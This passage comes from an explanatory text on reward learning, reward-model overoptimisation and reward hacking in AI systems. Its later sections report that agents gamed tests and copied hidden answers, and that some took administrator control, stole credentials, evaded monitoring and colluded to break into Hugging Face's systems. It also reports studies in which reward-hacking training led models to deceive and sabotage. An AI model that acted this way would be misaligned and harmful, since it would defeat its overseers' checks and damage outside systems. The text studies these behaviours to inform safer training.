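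Raters can also be fooled, because they see only a clip of the behavior. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand from Christiano and colleagues' work that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, by moving between the ball and the camera. More labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the same behavior.

### How do people choose between clips?

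A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from a careful rater with a full view if the formula for interpreting her choices is wrong. The standard formula assumes that she compares the total reward within each clip (the partial return), but people also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger. In one clip it drives two steps towards the charger, and in another it drives two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either clip, although almost anyone would choose the first.

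Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the robot starts five steps from the charger, its best return is −5. Driving two steps away gives a return of −2 and leaves seven steps to go, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. Driving towards the charger has a regret of 0. Replacing partial return with regret in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.98 that the rater chooses the first clip.

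Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return instead:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T)

This adds the reward in the clip to V(s_T), the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow the final state. The two proposals give the same results for the first two clips below but different results for the last two.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
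|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 5 steps from the charger, drives 2 towards it | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Starts 5 steps from the charger, drives 2 away | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Starts 10 steps from the charger, drives 2 towards it | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| Starts 1 step from the charger, drives 2 away | −2 | 4 | −5 |

A rater who judges by regret prefers the third clip to the fourth because the robot drives well in it, while a rater who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the fourth because the robot ends up closer to its charger.

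Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. The reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies that suited people better. However, the model assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less plausible for tasks they don't know well.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a rater who wants a robot to reach treasure. She wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, so she prefers clips in which it moves left. An agent that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes she knows this too, will infer that she finds something on the left rewarding. An agent that uses the bootstrapped return instead attributes her choice to a mistaken value estimate V, and the reward it infers remains correct.

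They also worked out when each formula would recover a suitable reward from unlimited comparisons. For choices that depend on regret, they assumed that the agent knows how the environment works.

| How people actually choose | Fitted with partial return | Fitted with regret | Fitted with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
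| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not generally | Not generally | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the most robust of the three, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from simulated raters on a grid of 25 squares. With short clips that ended in different squares, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to estimate the rewards well, nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. Showing pairs of clips that end in the same state speeds up learning, because the final state's value, V(s_T), cancels out.

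Partial return remains common because it is simpler and much existing research builds on it, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). That paper tries the reverse approach of getting people to choose the way the formula assumes.

### When the reward model learns value instead

The harm from assuming the wrong formula for people's preferences depends on how they choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns the advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for all others.

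This error is fairly benign. The advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V\* as the potential, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The main danger is that comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's overall level. Suppose a robot repeatedly drives one step away from its charger and one step back, with an average advantage of −1 per step. If the learned reward is 1.5 too high everywhere, the same driving earns an average of 0.5 per step. Without discounting, the robot can then earn more by driving back and forth forever than by reaching its charger and ending the episode.

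If people judge by bootstrapped return, the same fitting method can be much more harmful. Marklund and colleagues proved this for clips that show a single move. When a rater compares two moves from the same state, her choice depends on the difference in value between the two states they lead to, but under the partial-return formula it can only reflect a difference in reward. With enough comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward becomes the value function plus a constant.

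For the courier robot described earlier, holding a parcel is worth 18.6 more than waiting for one, and delivering it is worth 19.8 more. If these values are used as rewards, the robot earns 18.6 per step by holding its first parcel forever but about 0.4 per step by delivering every parcel. Longer clips mix reward and value, and in this environment even a small share of value can stop the robot from delivering parcels.

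An agent trained on a learned reward seems to have failed in this way in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a valuable key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy explains that people had preferred clips in which the agent approached the key, so the reward model rewarded the agent for being near it.

His notes credit the experiment to Christiano and colleagues, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among the seven games they used. Marklund and colleagues credit it to Ibarz and colleagues, who did use the game. The 2018 paper's text doesn't mention the ladder, but it links to videos of agents exploiting their reward models.

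### Many rewards fit the same choices

Even with the right formula, several reward functions may fit the comparisons equally well, as they can with demonstrations. This problem, called partial identifiability, matters when the functions have different optimal policies.

One such difference is in the size of rewards. If a labeller always picks the clip with more points, she gives the same answer for 10 points against 6 as for 100 against 6. Suppose an agent can take a certain 6 points or an even chance of a jackpot or nothing. It should refuse the gamble if the jackpot is 10 points, because the gamble then averages 5, but accept if the jackpot is 100, because the average is then 50. The labeller ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the agent can't learn from her answers whether to gamble.

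Raters who sometimes make mistakes can provide this information because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose 10 over 6 less reliably than 100 over 6. Knox and colleagues proved that if raters never make mistakes, even unlimited comparisons under the partial-return model may not identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons may also fail to identify one if episodes can differ in length or if each clip shows only one step.

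Seaquest shows the practical effect. The player's submarine has to surface for air and can earn a large reward by rescuing divers. Ibarz and colleagues report that the comparisons did not capture how much more a full rescue was worth than shooting enemies. They had also replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which the agent could outweigh by staying underwater and shooting for longer. The agent never learned to surface and scored 500, while the same algorithm using the real score reached 12,400.

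Comparisons also do not determine the reward for behaviour that appears in none of the clips. When the agent first tries such behaviour, the network still outputs a reward for it, which depends on how the network generalises from other situations.

### Accurate predictions, bad policies

A reward model may learn to reward a feature that only accompanies good behaviour. Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their reward models predicted preferences in held-out data almost perfectly, but agents trained with them behaved badly. Irrelevant features that correlated with the true reward made the problem worse, as did noisy labels and hiding part of the state from the reward model.

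Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. It will predict people's choices well as long as longer answers are also more informative. But a language model trained on this reward can make its answers longer without making them more informative.

Researchers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons of the same kind as its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy when the data covers every state and action. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can have an average error that low and the policy trained on it can still be bad.

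The vacuum robot shows why. Suppose its learned reward equals the true one except for tipping out the bin, where it is +10 instead of −5. If only one training step in 10,000 shows tipping, the average error is 0.0015. But the learned reward for tipping outweighs the penalty for the dirt that follows, so the trained robot vacuums, tips out its bin and repeats. Its true return is −25.6, compared with −9.05 for the best policy. This happens only if the learned reward for tipping exceeds about 8.1. Ruling it out would require an average error below about 0.0013, or below 0.000013 if only one step in a million showed tipping.

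If a learned reward overrates a step that is rare in its training data, training a policy on that reward can make the step common. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar failures remain possible even when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The Atari results are consistent with this. The reward models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fitted their labels almost as closely as possible, partly because most pairs of clips contained no points and counted as ties. When these models were frozen, agents exploited both. In Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, since the game awards points continuously and many clips differed by a single point. But the model had learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well.

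### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means continuing to increase the proxy reward after the true reward has stopped rising. Measuring it with people would require a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its output the gold reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised the language model's answers against each proxy and measured the gold reward.

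They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was PPO. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

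best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

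Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger policy networks could exploit a faulty reward more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

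Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two rewards. If the proxy is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. This kind of noise can make gold reward rise more slowly but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which the proxy is less reliable.

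Methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve given above for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the most recent measurements of how much extra comparisons help. It used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it reports the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

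Their theory explains the slow growth. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of N such draws grows like √(2 log N), so if every answer suits every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only about 24%.

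For the smallest proxies, log M fitted the data about as well as √(log M), so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Both they and Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as correct by definition. Errors in the labels, like the one with the robotic hand, would add to what they measured.

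### Do fresh labels repair the reward?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When it was regularly updated with new labels, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the labels were noisy. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' earlier finding that collecting every comparison at the start worked badly.

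Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4βd, and gaining that much again would take 16 rounds in total. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

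Labelling took little time in the Atari experiments. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. But the contractors had to label new clips roughly every six hours while the agent trained, in around 42 sessions over ten days, averaging about 12 minutes each. The number of labels per round also fell during training. By the end, the labeller made only about five comparisons for every 100,000 steps and would probably miss an exploit until it became common. This delay is harmless in a game, but a real robot could do damage before the labeller noticed the exploit.

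Collecting new labels during training doesn't prevent misspecification if the labels favour the wrong behaviour. The contractors supplied new labels throughout training, but the agents trained on them still became passive in Montezuma's Revenge and dropped the ball to get easy hits in Pong and Breakout. The reward models had learned what the contractors favoured, and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced those preferences.

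## What happens when language models are trained against automatic checks?

For some tasks, a program can grade a language model's answer without a reward model. It can run the model's code on a set of tests, or check the model's solution to an equation against a known answer. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward, and it is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Once someone has written the tests or the answers, nobody has to judge the model's answers during training.

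Test results don't depend on how long an answer is or how confident it sounds, so tests avoid some of the errors of learned rewards. But passing the tests is still a proxy for doing the task, and language models often pass in ways their developers did not intend.

### Marking a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), mentioned earlier, is a common way to train on such marks. For each prompt x, it works as follows:

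1. The model writes several answers, choosing tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. A program runs the check and gives each answer yᵢ a score rᵢ.
3. The program converts each score into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where m is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation.
4. Training changes the model's weights in proportion to the sum of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), with a limit on how far one update can go.

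As in other policy-gradient methods, a positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose the model writes four programs, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two programs that passed an advantage of +1 and the two that failed an advantage of −1.

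| Scores in the group | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |

If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. If only one passes, its advantage is larger than when two pass, so training pushes hardest towards passing answers when they are rare.

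The check scores only the finished answer, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. When a program passes, training reinforces whatever the model did to produce it, whether it reasoned soundly or searched for the expected output and copied it.

### Where the check and the task come apart

Tests may cover only part of the task. Suppose a model has to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests use the years 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A correct program passes and gets a reward of 1. A program that checks only whether the year divides by 4 gets the same reward, although it is wrong about 1900, and so does a program that only stores the four expected answers.

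Training tasks often have few tests. For example, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used GRPO to train models on hard programming-contest problems with at most ten tests each.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of partial tests in 30 larger projects, from a parser for a data format to a whole operating system. They gave coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) tests of each feature on its own, and held back tests that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but an agent that made no attempt to exploit the tests would also produce a gap if its program had bugs in how the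 features interact.

A task can also be faulty. OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, discussed below, describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a test website and give it a particular time. The agent couldn't set the time through the website, but it discovered that it could take administrator control of its computer, changed the time that way and received a positive reward. If a task has no intended solution, any solution that passes is unintended, and it will often be the only pass in its group, so it gets a large advantage.

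Finally, an agent may be able to access the grader or the answer. In another of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent gained access to where the library was stored, copied it into its submission and earned the reward. In other cases, agents have changed the tests, altered the scoring code or looked up a published solution. Unlike an Atari agent, which could only press the game's buttons, a coding agent can often run any command on the machine that holds its tests.

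### How often do models exploit the checks?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some of the first reward-hacking rates for a leading model. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, examined OpenAI's o3 on automatically scored software and research tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers a range of models on tool-use tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for cybersecurity tasks in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports one of the exact rates. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, includes rates for coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly.

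| Who measured | Model and tasks | What counted as hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, software tasks (HCAST) | Attempts that another model flagged and people confirmed | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3, AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | Attempts that people found, starting from unusually high scores | Over 43 times the HCAST rate |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Several models, tool-use tasks | Use of an exploit, such as a leaked answer | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
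| AISI | GPT-5.4, cybersecurity tasks | Actions outside the task's scope or rules, flagged by another model | 14.1% of runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | Hacks on problems with no honest solution | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the tasks and definitions differ. Even for a single model, rates vary with the tasks: o3 hacked in about 30% of RE-Bench runs, over 43 times its rate on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have made o3 more likely to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

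The rates are also probably too low. METR tried both of its detection methods on the same runs of an older model. Both found the same two hacks, but the search for high scores missed two others and the monitoring model missed one. AISI likewise describes its rates as lower bounds.

The boat-racing agent described earlier had no concept of a race, but o3 could often recognise that a hack was not what the user wanted. After it produced one such plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried adding instructions to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, but o3 still planned a hack in most runs. It also did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR acknowledges that o3 may have found that story contrived.

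Hacking is more common when a task is difficult or its instructions are unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports hacking by all three commercial coding agents it covers, and far more on problems with ambiguous instructions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, ran nine coding models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects. Each task was to make a change that the project's programmers had since made, so their published version was effectively the answer. Gui removed that version from the models' copy of the project, blocked internet access and let the models read files but not edit them.

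Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after an attempt to solve the task legitimately had stalled. The models searched the project's history, then the raw storage behind it, then the rest of the computer. Gui argues that they learned this in training environments that leaked their answers. The behaviour fits that explanation, but the study did not examine how the models were trained. Its definition of hacking also covers some inspections of installed software that a programmer might make for legitimate reasons.

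Cheating can make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

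AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. *EvilGenie* reports that hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks often did more harm, but they trained on the same faulty reward as the smaller ones. Successive commercial models, by contrast, differ in their training tasks, rewards and safety training as well as their size.

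All these rates come from tests, and METR points out that models receive no reward for their test scores. The tests show what models do after training, but researchers have to look at the training itself to find out whether it rewarded the behaviour.

### Can hacking in training lead to wider misbehaviour?

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training on graded tasks leads a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards good work, aiming for a high mark and aiming to do the task produce the same behaviour. To separate the two aims, Apollo trained models on artificial documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewarded, so that it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models were intermediate versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They often did what they believed the grader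 rewarded, and did so more as training went on. Released models also go through safety training, so this result does not show how often they would do the same.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether learning to hack coding tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to hack and also began to deceive and sabotage, although the training had not directly taught it to do so.

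The wording of the training prompts affected how far the misbehaviour spread. Strict instructions not to hack made the model more likely to lie and sabotage. Telling it that hacking was acceptable during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still hacked. One explanation is that rewarding a model for hacking against instructions also rewards disobedience, so it may learn to disobey more generally, whereas a model that has permission to hack learns only to hack.

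*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour instead of removing it. The model then behaves well until something in its context triggers the old behaviour, so good results in ordinary tests may not show that a remedy has worked.

In a larger experiment in August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). The model learned to hack them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system even after describing the system as real. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, evade monitoring and give advice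 on making biological weapons if a grader seemed to want it.

Before this training, the model made no unauthorised attacks in the same tests, so the training is a likely cause of the change. The model's written reasoning also included statements of a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When a test had no obvious grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn reward, the model appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. They warn that normal behavioural tests would have given little indication of a problem.

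Bad behavior therefore seems to have spread differently in the two experiments. The 2025 model began sabotaging as well as cheating, while the 2026 model did harmful things mainly when they could raise its score. Differences in the models, prompts or training environments could explain this, but two experiments are too few to tell which matters.

Anthropic set up both experiments to elicit hacking. The 2025 model received hints, and Qi and colleagues chose environments with known loopholes. They consider their experiment a plausible imitation of a training run whose developer made little effort to prevent hacking. The results show that hacking during training can lead to serious misbehaviour, but not how often it does so when developers look for loopholes and close them.

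### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

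Faulty tasks played a large part. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents could already produce the text that counted as a solution. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work to check how they had obtained it, and they looked for ways to fool that check.

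The break-in happened during an evaluation, so no reward from it trained the agents, and a link to their earlier training is an inference. As evidence for the link, OpenAI's reviewers found in its training records that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had increased over the training runs behind the models in the incident, and that such behaviour had in some cases earned a reward. Qi and colleagues showed that training on hackable tasks could produce similar attacks in a simulation of the incident. Neither result establishes how the OpenAI agents would have behaved had they been trained without such rewards.

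After four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic looked for a cause in the models' training. Its investigators focused on biased reasoning, such as a model dismissing clear evidence that it was on the real internet. This kind of reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common during training, and the investigators found no single root cause. A model's behaviour in an incident can therefore have causes other than a reward for that behaviour.

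### Where checks work well

Mathematics problems with known answers are the best case for a verifiable reward. If the developer wants only the correct number, the answer key is right, and the program checks that the model's answer matches the key exactly, then the proxy reward and the true reward are the same function. Further training can't raise one while lowering the other, as it can with a reward model. The model could still hack the reward by finding the answer key, but the developer can keep the key on a separate machine and give the model no tools.

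A check on the final answer is a weaker proxy if the developer also wants sound reasoning. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that verifiable rewards are less robust than people often assume, because they usually don't depend on how the model reached its answer. A model can guess the right answer, or write a plausible derivation unrelated to its answer, and still get the full reward.

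The form of the question affects how much this matters. If the answer is yes or no, four random guesses will include two correct ones on average, so the group may well score 1, 0, 0, 1, as in the worked example. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

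Coding tasks are harder to check, but developers can repair them by adding tests, removing impossible tasks and blocking access to the answers. The GRPO calculation shows why this should help. Suppose two honest programs in a group of four pass, one honest program fails, and the fourth answer is an attempted hack. In the unrepaired environment, the hack also passes and gets a positive advantage. In the repaired one, it fails, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its advantage is −1. Training then makes the attempt less likely, even if nobody notices it. But the repair has to come before or during training. The models in Gui's environment had already finished training, and they still searched even though there was nothing to find.

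METR recommends repairing the scoring function when a monitor detects a hack, because penalising the model for being caught could teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses. A repair removes the reward for a loophole even when the monitor would miss its use.

Better training environments may have improved the behaviour of commercial models, though the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. In a simulation of one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning also became less common in successive models, and Anthropic suspects that updated training environments were the reason. In a separate test, Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning.

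Developers have to keep making repairs as they add new tasks and train more capable models. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as its training tasks become more complex. It also finds it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, because training runs are so large that small faults in tools and network connections keep appearing.

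## Why is a faulty reward hard to diagnose from a trained policy?

When a trained agent misbehaves, its designer can't easily tell from the network whether the reward is at fault. A deep Q-network outputs one number for each action, such as 3.1 for left and 3.4 for right. These numbers determine which way the agent goes, but they don't show whether it goes right because of a coin, a wall or the colour of the sky. The weights are also hard to interpret. Mnih and colleagues' first network has about 680,000 of them for a game with four actions, and no single weight corresponds to a goal. Researchers call such a network opaque because they can calculate everything it does but can't say what it responds to.

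Anyone who knows how the room works can recover the reward function from the vacuum robot's small, finished table of Q-values. Tipping out the bin on a clean floor has a value of 7.87 and leads to a state with a value of 8.74. Subtracting the discounted value of that state, 0.9 × 8.74, from 7.87 leaves 0, which is the reward for tipping. The same calculation for vacuuming gives 1. The calculation is much less useful for a deep network trained on a game, because the network's values are only approximate and nobody can list every screen the game might show.

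Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward from the trained policy would only recover the proxy reward, which the designer already has. To find out whether the proxy is misspecified, she has to compare it with what she wants.

### Rival causes of bad behaviour

A wrong reward is only one possible reason for bad behaviour. The agent may have explored too little, or training may have got stuck on a mediocre policy. For example, Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned to hold its brick and never stack it, although stacking would have earned more reward.

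The agent's observations may also be faulty. If a scratched lens hides one corner of the room, a vacuum robot may leave that corner dirty even with a perfect reward. (If the scratch affects the sensor that counts dirt for the reward, the reward itself is wrong.)

Finally, the agent may have learned to pursue something that was correlated with the reward during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it becomes visible when the environment changes. It differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent can't do anything useful in the new environment.

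| Cause | Proxy reward | True reward | Behaviour in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | Low | Keeps earning proxy reward wherever the same exploit works |
| Poor exploration or optimisation | Lower than a better policy would earn | Usually low | Poor in old and new environments alike |
| Faulty observations | Low where the missing information matters | Low in the same situations | Improves if the information becomes available and the agent can learn to use it |
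| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low after the change | High in training, low after the change | Skilful, but directed at the wrong thing |
| Loss of capability | High in training, low after the change | High in training, low after the change | Gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly |

The proxy reward is the easiest of these to check. If a boat circles a lagoon and gets a high score, the reward is probably faulty, but if it gets a low score, it probably needs better training. The causes can also occur together, and a wrong reward may do no visible harm until the environment changes.

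Filling in the true-reward column requires a measure of success independent of the training reward. Pan and colleagues could call the stopped car on the slip road a failure because they had recorded commute times as well as velocities. Most designers have no such record. If they had a reliable measure that was easy to compute, they would probably have trained on it. Without one, they can't tell from the training logs whether an agent has hacked its reward or done the task well, since both produce a high proxy reward. Someone then has to watch the agent or find another measure, and either may be slow or cover only a few episodes.

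### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

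The reward was correct because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how well the agent scores on the training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly.

Suppose the designer had instead given a reward of 10 for reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin normally sits. In every training level, the agent would receive this reward at the same moment and in the same amount as the reward for the coin, so training with the same random choices would produce an identical network. When the coin moved, this network would run past it. That behaviour would earn 10 under the reward for the spot, which would make the reward the fault, but 0 under the reward for the coin, which would make the learned goal the fault. Examining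 the network could not reveal which diagnosis was right, so the designer has to run her reward function on the new behaviour.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Rewriting the CoinRun reward would not help, but placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a test level.

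A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent would touch it by accident.

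Langosco and colleagues' agent had a policy that chose actions (the actor) and a network that estimated future reward (the critic). The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so the critic's values could be misleading about where the agent was heading. A deep Q-network has no separate actor, so its actions can't depart from its values in this way, but the values still don't show which feature they depend on.

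In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The courier robot that kept its parcel forever made a similar-looking mistake, but it got reward for holding the parcel, whereas this agent got none for collecting keys.

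### When training leaves the goal open

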